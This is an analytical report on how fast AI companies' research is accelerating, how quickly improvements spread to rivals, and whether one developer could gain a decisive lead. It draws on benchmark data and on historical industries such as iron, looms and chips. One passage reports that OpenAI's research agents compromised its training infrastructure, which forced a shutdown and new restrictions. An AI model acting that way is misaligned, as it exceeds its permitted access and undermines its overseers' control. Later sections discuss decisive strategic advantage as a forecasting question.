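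If Claude had taken over 26 per cent of the work people used to do and finished it instantly, people would have 74 per cent of that work left, and research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The real effect could be larger, because AI also helps with the work that people lead, or smaller, if much of what Claude leads is extra work of modest value. The share is more useful as a warning of what is coming than as a measure of current speed. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates Anthropic's data and expects Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027.

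The largest estimates come from staff opinion. In informal polls on the messaging service Slack, Anthropic employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work in October. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if it were exactly right, the company as a whole would be about 3.9 times as fast under Greenblatt's exponents, double what METR measured.

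Surveys in the spring had similar problems. Anthropic staff reported a median fourfold gain in output in March. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes a true fourfold gain to mean that the company would do equally well without AI if its staff worked four hours for every hour they work now, and calls that very unlikely. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

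People also misjudge their own speed. In METR's trial with open-source developers, participants thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, when it had made them about 20 per cent slower. AI tools have improved greatly since then, and Anthropic's staff are far more practised with them, but the trial shows that people's sense of their own speed can be badly wrong. In a later survey of AI users, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and value. AI can make new, minor tasks quick enough to be worth doing, so someone can finish many more tasks in a day without the value of their work growing as much.

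Of these figures, benchmark progress comes closest to measuring how much faster research has become, because it tracks the models that research produces rather than the activity that goes into it. It also allows comparison between companies if they all test their models on the same benchmarks. But it reflects every cause of progress, including hiring and new training methods, so estimating AI's share requires a further judgement like METR's 80 per cent.

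### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has published a good deal about its research activity but no figure for its overall research pace. In *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), the company said it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

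By mid-August, AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation were working 3.1 days for every day of human work, counting eight hours of an agent's running time as a day. Until June, agents had worked fewer days than people. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest-using tenth more than $7,000. The number of experiments per researcher was higher in August than in any other month since records began in January 2025, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown a great deal.

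Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a very small part of what the agents wrote. OpenAI believes that agents are meaningfully accelerating research, but says that research as a whole probably won't speed up as much as these measures. These findings are close enough to METR's account of Anthropic that they give no reason to think either company has sped up much more than the other, but nobody can calculate the ratio without a figure for OpenAI's pace.

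OpenAI's statement also shows how automated research can slow a company down. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training and restored it with tighter restrictions. It paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. In August it put further security limits on Astra, its most capable class of model at the time, and the computing power used for Astra-class training runs fell by a further 59 per cent in a week. Researchers moved about 85 per cent of the freed computing power to other models. A pause like this can delay a leading company's work on its best system by weeks even while its chips stay in use, and a rival without the same problem gains that time.

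Google DeepMind gave the strongest published hint that companies differ in how much their research has sped up. In October it reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

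If AI had made Anthropic 1.7 times as fast and Google DeepMind no faster, the relative speed-up would be 1.7. If the two had previously progressed at the same pace, Anthropic would pull ahead each year by about as much progress as either used to make in eight months. A developer that kept this up for a few years would have a very large lead.

The difference may not be that large. The companies use different indices, and METR's estimates for a single company range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method. Google DeepMind's account has also changed. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) covers an interview from the end of November, weeks after the October report, in which the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. The speed-up may have arrived in between, the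 company's index may not have captured it, or the two statements may describe different things.

Companies may also have reasons to overstate or understate how much their research has sped up. While METR worked, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling on the industry to slow down (Chan and Huamani 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). A fast pace could impress investors and also support the case for a slowdown.

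Unreleased models make it harder to compare companies. METR saw Anthropic's unreleased models, but Anthropic's index takes other developers' results from Epoch AI's public data. The index therefore omits rivals' newest systems until they are released, which makes those companies look slower than they are. A fair comparison would apply one index to several companies' internal models over the same months and estimate AI's contribution at each company. METR has done this kind of work at one company.

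Rivals can also buy part of a leader's speed-up, because the leading companies sell their coding agents. Prime Intellect, for example, used both OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents for its speedrun search. The leader's advantage from agents at any time is then the gap between the models it uses and the models it sells. dprkay noticed that two of Anthropic's unreleased models scored only 1.6 to 1.7 points above public models of the same date, or about three weeks of progress at the current pace. Companies may differ more in how much they can use their agents. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, guesses that AI companies run their own models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as outsiders do.

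## How quickly improvements reach other developers

A leading developer that sells its agents gives rivals part of its research speed-up, and its other improvements reach them by several routes. The time this takes is called the diffusion delay. The longer it is, the more improvements the leader has that its rivals lack. Companies rarely learn when a rival adopted a particular improvement, so analysts can't observe the delay directly and can only measure the gap between finished models.

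### The two leading developers

The top two developers are nearly level on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in autumn 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so the two-point gap equals about seven weeks of progress. Both companies have since released newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) puts at the top of the index. On a separate index, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) puts Fable 5.2 first, GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon about two points behind Astra.

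Which model ranks first depends on the task. GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics, while Fable 5.1 led in software engineering, 167 to 164. Research agents spend much of their time on code, so the developer at the top of a general index may not have the best automated researchers.

The gap was much wider at the start of 2024. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it that February. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from then to June 2026, which stayed on top for a median of about seven weeks. Companies often overtake their own models, however, so a company's lead can last longer than any one model's. OpenAI held first place for 194 days from September 2024, with o1-mini and then o1, and again for about seven months in 2025, with four models in a row, until Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed it that November. Over the following ten months the lead moved between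 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and none kept it for 100 days. Epoch AI treats any increase as a change of leader, however small, so some of these changes are within the margin of error.

### Closed and open-weight models

Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the highest-scoring open model available and counted back to the last date when the best closed model was not significantly better. This test is lenient, because an open model counts as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5 per cent of resampled datasets. If the open model's own score has to be higher, the lag is six months. The average difference in score was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at 14 points a year, so the six-month figure is probably more accurate.

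Epoch AI earlier estimated the gap between open and closed models at three months and 7 points for January 2023 to October 2025. The gap has therefore widened slightly, if at all. Epoch AI thinks its method may understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed developers don't always release their best models.

The newest figures are in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which uses a different index. For each major open model, Raschka measures the time from when a commercially available closed model first reached the same score to when the open model's weights were released.

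| Open-weight model | Developer | Weights public | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot (China) | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | December 2026 | 175 |

These lags have shown no steady trend since 2024. They also grow by a day each day until the next open release, so by 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese open model, was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind, about three months more.

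Tests that developers cannot prepare for show larger gaps between models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, chose its benchmarks before it saw any results and included some that are not public. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* put that model, the strongest Chinese one CAISI had tested, about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the lag looked more like two months. DeepSeek's model scored 90 per cent on a public set of hard science questions, against 96 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On an unpublished test of moving software from one programming language to another, it scored 44 per cent, against 78 for GPT-5.5.

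Other estimates fall in a similar range. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen, according to Epoch AI. In cyber capabilities, the best open model was six to seven months behind in October 2026, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported that in August the UK's AI Security Institute had estimated the gap at four to seven months and found that it was closing.

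Open-weight models have stayed roughly three to eight months behind the best closed models since 2024, depending on the test. That gap is surprisingly small given the difference in resources. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Many of the leaders' improvements must be reaching the followers somehow.

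### What a steady gap in months hides

A follower's gap in capability is its lag multiplied by the pace of progress. A developer four months behind is 2 points behind if the frontier rises by 6 points a year, the pace of models without reasoning training. The same lag leaves it nearly 5 points behind at the recent pace of 14 points a year, and more than 9 points behind if that pace doubles to 28. Tracking only the lag in months would miss this growing gap in capability.

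The effect is larger for measures that grow by doubling. METR measures how long a task, in hours of skilled human work, a model can complete half of the time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates from a fit to METR's data that open models are 4.4 months behind closed models, whose task length doubles every 5.5 months. Closed models can therefore complete tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long. Claude Opus 4.6 can complete tasks of about 12 hours, so an open model of the same date would complete tasks of about 7 hours.

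If closed models' task length doubled every month and open models stayed 4.4 months behind, closed models' task length would be 2^4.4, or about 21, times that of open models. The leader could then give its agents a month of work at a time while the follower's agents could handle only about a day, and published estimates would still put the follower 4.4 months behind.

In Mozilla's fit, the task length of open models doubles every 3.9 months, faster than that of closed models. If both trends lasted, open models would catch up in about eleven months. But the lag estimated from Epoch AI's index has increased.

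Followers' models can also become useful for new kinds of work while their lag behind the leader stays the same. According to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), almost nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work in early 2025, whereas Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its business. A follower with agents that can code and run experiments can automate part of its own research, even if the leader's agents are better.

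### Internal and released models

The gaps described so far are between models that the public can use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) distinguishes unreleased models from internally deployed ones, which do work that shapes the developer's own AI research, development or operational infrastructure. A publicly available model can also be internally deployed, with better tools and far more computing power than a customer would buy. So even when a developer releases a model quickly, outsiders may not have its whole research system.

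No one regularly publishes a measure of the gap between internal and released models. The known cases come from companies' later disclosures. According to Buck's *How useful is the information you get*, OpenAI held GPT-4 for about seven months before releasing it, and kept the work behind o1, its first reasoning model, secret for at least ten months, from November 2023 to September 2024. Waits have probably become shorter since, and the two unreleased Anthropic models that METR saw in 2026 were only about three weeks of progress ahead of public ones.

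Buck guesses that inside access is worth 2.5 months of foresight, which is close to the median view of the AI company staff he asked. But he counts only information that helps make AI safer, and he thinks training techniques have been the least important part of that information. A rival would care most about training techniques, so 2.5 months is a poor estimate of how long those stay private.

### Papers and staff

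Advances can spread quickly once people know they are possible. A small academic team came close to reproducing DeepMind's protein-structure program AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, although little information was public. After OpenAI released o1, several developers built reasoning models within months, sometimes with several times less computing power. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed once one had done it. Even a developer that understood a new method immediately would need perhaps three months to train a model with it.

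Published research helps leading developers as well as those behind them. Large companies read the academic literature and can copy methods that Chinese developers publish, such as DeepSeek's training algorithm GRPO. Epoch AI doubts that copying helps poorer developers much more than richer ones.

Automated research should shorten the time from publication to use, since agents can read a new paper at once and start testing it. Agents are not yet reliable at this, as the replication tests described earlier showed. Automated research may also reduce how much gets published. Human researchers want credit and build careers on papers, but agents don't, so a company whose agents make most of its discoveries faces less pressure from its staff to publish them.

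Staff who change employer can carry unpublished methods with them. Researchers have left OpenAI for smaller developers such as Mistral AI in France, while the richest companies hire the best people from other developers. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek after adjusting for the cost of living, and most Chinese researchers who join American institutions stay there. Gossip also spreads some of this knowledge. Buck says that staff at one AI company often give him good gossip about another.

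No good measurement exists of how fast improvements spread when staff move between developers, but automated research should slow this spread because fewer employees will know the details. A researcher who leaves may remember the three most important ideas but not the settings of 500 small ones. But a new employer with good agents could reconstruct some of those details from a vague description, so what the researcher does remember would become more useful.

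### Distillation and paid access

In early 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training their own models on the answers of its Claude models, a practice called distillation. According to Epoch AI, training on about 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words) is enough to transfer much of DeepSeek-R1's ability to another model, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude.

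How much distillation helps a follower depends on the size of the model that learns. R1 scored 71.5 per cent on a set of hard science questions. A distilled model nearly as large as R1 scored 62.1 per cent, and one a twenty-fifth of R1's size scored 33.8 per cent. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation lets a follower match broad capabilities with several times less computing power. That would narrow a tenfold gap in computing power but not close it. A follower also has to do its own reinforcement learning to get the best reasoning.

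Distillation is probably the fastest large channel, because it starts as soon as the leader offers a model for sale. It copies a model's capabilities but not the methods used to build it. Buck points out that distillation makes open-weight models look closer to the frontier than their developers' methods are. A follower three months behind on benchmarks could therefore be much further behind in withheld improvements. If the leader stopped selling its best models, the follower could no longer distill them, and this larger gap would become visible.

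Automated research would not change the basic process of distillation, though agents could write better questions for the stronger model to answer. But it would give the leading developer a new reason to restrict access to its strongest model, because a model that is good at AI research is more useful in-house and its answers are more useful to rivals. One interviewee in the study described below expects developers to train a large model, keep it for themselves, and sell only cheaper models distilled from it.

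Rivals can also pay to use the leader's agents for research. The delay is then the time between the leader's first internal use of a model and its release. Prices are falling fast. According to Artificial Analysis, OpenAI's smaller GPT-6.2 Sol performs about as well as GPT-6 Astra at roughly 15 per cent of the cost per task.

Automated research would make buying access to the leader's agents the most valuable channel, as long as the leader keeps selling it. But followers may not be able to afford to use the agents as heavily as the leader does. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. In August, the median researcher there used $600 worth a day. A rival with 100 researchers would pay about $15 million a year to match that, and $120 million a year after three more doublings.

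### Theft and rediscovery

There is little public evidence on theft, and nobody has measured how quickly stolen improvements turn into better models. However, the material a thief would need to take is changing. A list of several hundred changes to a training recipe might fit in a few megabytes, while the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, would fill about 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run the model.

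Human researchers keep much of what they know in their heads, while agents record every experiment, including the failures, and systems like AlphaEvolve store their best results in a database. A thief who copied such a database might get a year of small improvements at once, so automated research would make each successful theft more damaging. It could also make thefts rarer, because fewer people would need access. The leading developer could strengthen its security in response, although restrictions like those OpenAI imposed in July 2026 also slow the developer's own research.

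A rival may also find an improvement independently, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with the Chinchilla scaling laws. The main counterexample is o1. Buck has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies also knew how to train reasoning models, yet none released one in the ten months that OpenAI kept its work secret. DeepSeek matched o1's early versions 130 days after OpenAI released them, and OpenAI's announcement probably helped it a lot by showing where to look.

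Automated research should speed up rediscovery more than any other channel. More agents try more ideas, and they often try the same ones, as the experiment with six isolated agents showed. Agents that rivals buy from the same company will probably also share the same habits.

### Small gains against named breakthroughs

This makes small improvements look easy for rivals to find, but they could also be harder to spot than a breakthrough. Everyone who used o1 could see that long reasoning worked, and competitors immediately began trying to reproduce it. Users don't notice a change that saves half a per cent of training time, so a rival doesn't know there is anything to copy.

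Some evidence suggests that improvements can be slow to reach other developers. Google used its rule for assigning jobs to machines for more than a year before publishing it, and no outsider seems to have noticed. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for the training data, so even developers that release their weights keep many small choices private. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs, which suggests that they have to discover a lot for themselves.

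Named breakthroughs can also stay hidden. OpenAI concealed its work on reasoning models for ten months, longer than most lags between open and closed models, until a model's release revealed it. A small improvement might stay secret after the release of the model that contains it, but a method that gives the model a new ability probably won't.

Small changes are also easy to copy once they are visible. In October 2026, a team at Epoch AI gave the model GLM-5.3 a set of security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the model turned them into working one-click attacks on six releases of the browser for roughly $1,000 each. Writing these attacks differs from training AI, but it also involves reading a small change to a program, working out what it achieves and using it. An agent that can do this could probably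 do the same with a leaked change to a training recipe.

Small gains are therefore harder to copy only because they are harder to find out about. Reproducing them is no harder, and automation shortens that stage most. A follower that never learns of the leader's small gains has to search for its own, and a leader with more agents and chips can search faster.

### Reasons to withhold and reasons to sell

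Since distillation and paid access both depend on what the leader sells, much of the future delay depends on its business decisions. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, which asked what they expected companies to do. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits.

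Seventeen of the 25 people expected companies or governments to keep a growing share of systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Twenty people gave a clear answer on whether companies would release models that can do AI research. Ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers, including three who said it would depend on the company.

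The most common reason for withholding such a model, given in 12 interviews, was that selling it would speed up competitors. Ten people mentioned limited computing power, because chips serving customers cannot be used for research. One of them suggested that $100,000 of computing might do research that would cost $1 million in salaries, in which case the company would earn more by using the model than by renting it out. Six mentioned security, or the risk that others would distil or reverse-engineer the model.

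Money was also the main reason to sell, again in ten interviews. Companies need revenue and investors, and a startup founder in the study said, "Holding a model back is expensive." Seven people expected governments to step in if a company tried to keep such systems to itself. Four said that customers know things about their own industries that an AI company doesn't, so both would gain from trade. Three doubted that secrecy would work, citing departing staff, spies and other developers making the same discoveries.

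Spending since then has strengthened the financial argument. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. It could not pay for that without customers. Cloutier and colleagues put its yearly revenue at more than $65 billion in August. If holding back its best model let rivals take a tenth of that revenue, Anthropic would lose about $6.5 billion a year, or roughly a sixth of its computing bill at the third-quarter rate. A company that expected the model to double its research speed might well accept losses at that rate for a few months.

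The study is more useful as a list of reasons than as a forecast. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and only 25 agreed, ten of whom came through personal contacts or other participants' recommendations. One author developed the categories alone, and Claude sorted participants' positions for the main charts. Most importantly, the interviewees were researchers, who don't usually decide what a company releases, and they spoke before any company had restricted a leading model as Anthropic did the following spring.

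### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it generally, citing a leap in its ability to hack computer systems. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. A June review by Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but a less clear practical gain in finding them.

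Anthropic said it limited the release for security reasons, and *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models how this can help. Attackers and defenders improve together if everyone gets a new AI model at once, but if defenders get it first, they can begin fixing their systems while attackers remain one generation behind. With the paper's settings, early access for defenders lowered the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.26. This benefit came from the gap between the two sides rather than from the AI model's capability.

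Restricting access to a model for security reasons can also widen its developer's lead. Anthropic published test results about a month after it began using Mythos Preview internally, according to Buck, so its staff had the model from around March. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Rivals therefore waited about three months before they could buy or distil a comparable model.

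Access to Fable 5 lapsed after its launch and returned on 1 July. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) notes that Anthropic could send requests flagged by the model's safeguards to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Such rerouting lets a company earn money from a model while withholding some of its abilities. A developer could use the same method to weaken its agents only when customers asked them to do AI research. That would fit the mixed answers in the interview study better than either complete secrecy or full release.

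Three months of exclusive use did not give Anthropic a lasting lead on public benchmarks. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and its top version scored 162 on Epoch AI's index against 161 for Fable 5. OpenAI could hardly have built GPT-5.6 in a month by studying Fable 5, so it must have been making comparable progress independently. On this measure, Anthropic's lead from the restriction lasted about four months from its first internal use of Mythos Preview.

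Chinese developers took longer to catch up in cyber capabilities, where the restriction mattered most. In May Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous of these capabilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3. *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (Axios, 2026) reported that it rivalled Fable and GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks. But it did worse when the British and American governments' testing institutes assessed its hacking ability in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. It scored 32.2 per cent overall, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

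Anthropic's restriction may explain some of that difference, but Chinese models also lagged in hacking before Mythos, and Chinese developers have less computing power. Kimi K3 appeared five weeks after Fable 5, too soon for Moonshot to have trained much of it on Fable's answers. A better test will be whether the hacking gap shrinks in the year after Fable 5's release, now that other developers can query a model of this class.

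## What other industries and past technological leads show

Robin Hanson based his expectation that developers would stay level on how innovation has gone in other industries, so the records of those industries are a fair test of it. Several industries advanced through long runs of small improvements. In some, rivals stayed close because they shared their findings, while in others the most experienced firm kept an advantage, at least for a few years.

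### Iron, steam and cloth

Iron makers in Cleveland, in the north-east of England, shared their furnace designs openly between 1850 and 1875, a practice the economic historian Robert Allen called collective invention in 1983. When a new furnace ran more cheaply than the rest, competitors learned its design and running costs, and the next firm to build went a little further in the same direction. Furnaces grew steadily taller and the air blown into them hotter, and both changes saved fuel. Nuvolari, in *Open source software development*, explains that the information spread through engineering societies, technical journals and private conversation, and that the firms did not patent what they shared. Nuvolari (2001), in *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution*, adds that the firms devoted few resources to searching for new knowledge.

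Allen traced this openness to conditions in the district. No theory could predict how a furnace would perform, so other firms' furnaces were an engineer's best guide. Independent consulting engineers moved from firm to firm and built their reputations by making their results known. Most ironmasters also owned nearby ore mines or mining rights, so cheaper smelting anywhere in Cleveland made their ore more valuable.

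AI researchers also lack a theory that predicts how a large model will turn out. But a Cleveland firm needed its neighbours' results because it built a furnace only now and then, whereas a developer whose agents run thousands of experiments has plenty of its own. Companies whose products become more valuable as AI improves are roughly comparable to the ore mines. A company that rents out computing power, as Amazon does, can gain from good free models because its customers need somewhere to run them. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly sell access to their models, so they gain less when rivals improve.

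Cornwall's mines had a less open start. James Watt's 1769 patent covered a steam engine that eventually pumped about three times as much water per bushel of coal as the best earlier design. Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton charged mine owners a third of the fuel savings and refused to license the invention, which frustrated local engineers who were working on improvements. The patent ran out in 1800, and over the following decades Cornish engineers shared designs and made steady small gains. One firm's control of a large breakthrough had concentrated the industry, and many small advances later opened it up, as Hanson would expect.

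Firms often stop sharing their improvements, however. Bessen and Nuvolari, in *Diffusing new technology without dissipating rents*, argue that sharing costs firms little only while an older technology still sets the price. Suppose a yard of cloth costs 10 cents to weave by hand and 6 on a power loom, and there are too few power looms to supply everyone, so cloth sells for 10 cents. A mill that cuts its cost to 5 cents earns 5 cents a yard whether or not its competitors learn how. Once power looms supply the whole market, competition pushes the price down to 6 cents. A mill that keeps its improvement secret then earns 1 cent a yard, but if it shares the improvement, competition pushes the price down to 5 cents and it earns nothing.

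American cotton weaving moved from sharing designs towards patenting them as power looms replaced handlooms. In 1817 the mechanic William Gilmour built what became the industry's standard loom, took no patent on it and let another mechanic have the drawings for $10. By 1835 the labour needed to weave a yard of coarse cloth had fallen from 39.6 minutes on a handloom to 8.3. The Boston Manufacturing Company did patent its looms, but it earned only $8,354 from licences between 1817 and 1823, when it paid $718,000 in dividends. Power looms had replaced handlooms by 1833, and inventors patented all the significant weaving inventions of the next two decades. Bessen and Nuvolari allow that other causes probably contributed to the move to patenting.

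The leading AI developers already compete mainly with one another, so under this model they have little reason to share. They might have more reason to share in fields where people still do most of the work, because human wages would keep prices up for every developer.

### How long firms kept secrets

Most firms try to keep their methods secret, but rivals learn them anyway. In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published data from 100 American firms showing that rivals generally knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and had details of how it worked within about a year.

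A year's delay in catching up does little harm to competition where technology moves slowly. If costs fall by 3 per cent a year, the leader's costs are only about 3 per cent lower than those of a rival one year behind. If software efficiency doubles every three months, the recent pace that Davidson and Houlden assume for AI, the leader's software is 16 times as efficient as that rival's. So leaks at the speed Mansfield found could keep manufacturers roughly level but still leave AI developers far apart.

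Learning a secret is also easier than using it. Gilmour could not get his own loom to work until a weaver who knew English looms showed him how, and a shortage of people with such skills held back power weaving for two decades. Firms can also slow leaks through the courts. Agarwal, Ganco and Ziedonis found that semiconductor companies with a reputation for suing over their patents lose less know-how when employees leave, according to a summary by SSTI, an American organisation that promotes innovation.

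### Learning by doing in chip making

Making memory chips involves continual small adjustments. Early in a chip's production, as much as 90 per cent of output can be faulty, and with experience the figure can fall below 10 per cent. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) measured how much of this experience stays inside the firm, using quarterly data from 1974 to 1992 on 32 firms and seven generations of DRAM, the standard type of computer memory.

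Firms do not publish their production costs, so Irwin and Klenow inferred them from the market price, each firm's market share and an assumption about how strongly demand responds to price. They then asked which measure of past output best explained the fall in costs. On average, cost fell by about 20 per cent each time a firm's experience doubled, where

experience = own past output + about 0.3 × everyone else's past output

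A firm learns about three times as much from a chip it makes itself as from a chip made by a rival. But rivals together usually produce more than three times as much as any one firm, so a typical firm gains most of its experience from their production. Knowledge spread between countries as easily as within them.

The formula shows how much this spillover protects competition. In a market where firms have made 100 units in all, 20 of them by the leader and 5 by a small rival, the leader's experience is 20 + 0.3 × 80 = 44 and the rival's is 5 + 0.3 × 95 = 33.5. The leader's costs are about 8 per cent lower than the rival's, compared with 36 per cent lower if nothing spilled over. But if the leader has made 90 units and its only rival 10, the leader's costs are 26 per cent lower even with spillover. Automated research could make the number of experiments each developer runs that uneven.

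Chipmakers carried over little of their experience from one generation of chip to the next. Irwin and Klenow found economically significant carryover in only two of the seven cases they tested. Between the 16K and 64K chips, seven firms entered the market and five left. AI developers probably carry over more, since a change that improves one training recipe usually goes into the next. A new method can still make earlier advances matter less, as reasoning models did for a time.

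These estimates rest on a model of competition, and some are unstable. For one generation, the estimated learning rate dropped from 18 per cent to 1 per cent when Irwin and Klenow allowed for costs that fall over time regardless of learning. The market also did not stay crowded, despite frequent entry. Fujitsu, Toshiba and Mitsubishi each made at least six of the generations in the data, and all three had left the commodity DRAM business by 2002.

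Chip-making know-how is hard to transfer even when nobody is hiding it. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* attributes the learning curve to deliberate work to raise yields, and reports that some of the knowledge is specific to the place where engineers developed the process. IBM's engineers had more success sharing know-how within their own company, and in 1982 they described how plants in Germany and Vermont compared results and quickly adopted each other's improvements.

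The best-known case today is the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips that other companies design, including most of the world's most advanced ones. Its rivals Samsung and Intel can buy the same kind of lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. TSMC's lead therefore probably depends a good deal on what its engineers have learned about running them, and on having enough orders to keep learning. It is hard to say how much each contributes, so the case is weaker evidence than the DRAM estimates. Intel lost a similar lead in the late 2010s, when it spent years struggling with one new generation of its manufacturing process.

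### Which industries AI resembles

The table compares Cleveland's furnaces and the chip industry with AI software.

| Feature | Cleveland furnaces | Chip making | AI software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the know-how | Dimensions and temperatures, easy to report | Adjustments partly tied to one factory | Code and experiment records, easy to copy |
| Movement of staff | Consulting engineers worked for competing firms | Staff move, though some firms deter them from using what they know | Researchers move, but agents do not |
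| Secrecy | Little, because owners of ore gained from rivals' progress | Considerable | Considerable, and growing as research moves to agents |
| Scale | One firm's new furnace informed the whole district | Own output teaches about three times as much as a rival's | Depends on computing power, and most results stay in-house |

AI development is as secretive and large in scale as chip making, but its know-how is easier to copy. A chip maker that obtained TSMC's complete instructions would still need its own factories and years of practice. An AI developer that obtained a leader's training code and experiment records could use much of it within weeks, if it had enough chips. So a lead built from small software improvements would depend heavily on security, and one theft could remove much of that lead.

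None of these industries had a product that did the research, so they offer no close precedent for the feedback in the growth models. Their histories are better evidence about leaks than about how fast a leader can pull away.

### How long a lead would have to be

An advantage in one industry is far short of a decisive strategic advantage. Kokotajlo tried to estimate from military history how large a lead a decisive strategic advantage would take. He used the Elo rating from chess, in which a player rated 400 points above another wins about 90 per cent of the time. He claimed that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest state would have rated at least 400 points above the entire world of thirty years earlier.

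His examples come mostly from war at sea and in the air. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, when iron-hulled steamships arrived, and those ships were obsolete a decade or so later. A fighter plane could shoot down planes thirty years older until it ran out of ammunition. He also thought any great power of 1910 could have taken over Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had not resisted.

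Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expected progress to run 10 to 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, which would shorten the thirty years to between about four months and three years. Kokotajlo applied this to a scenario in which the leading project is six months ahead, and mistakenly equated six months with 15 to 150 years of earlier progress. The correct range is 5 to 50 years.

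Today's leads mostly fall short of his threshold. The seven weeks of progress separating the top two developers in autumn 2026 would count as about 13 years even at a hundredfold speed-up. A lag of six months, typical of open-weight models, would count as 50 years at that speed but only 5 at a tenfold one. Today's leads would also have to survive the speed-up, and Kokotajlo has withdrawn his claim that leads tend to lengthen.

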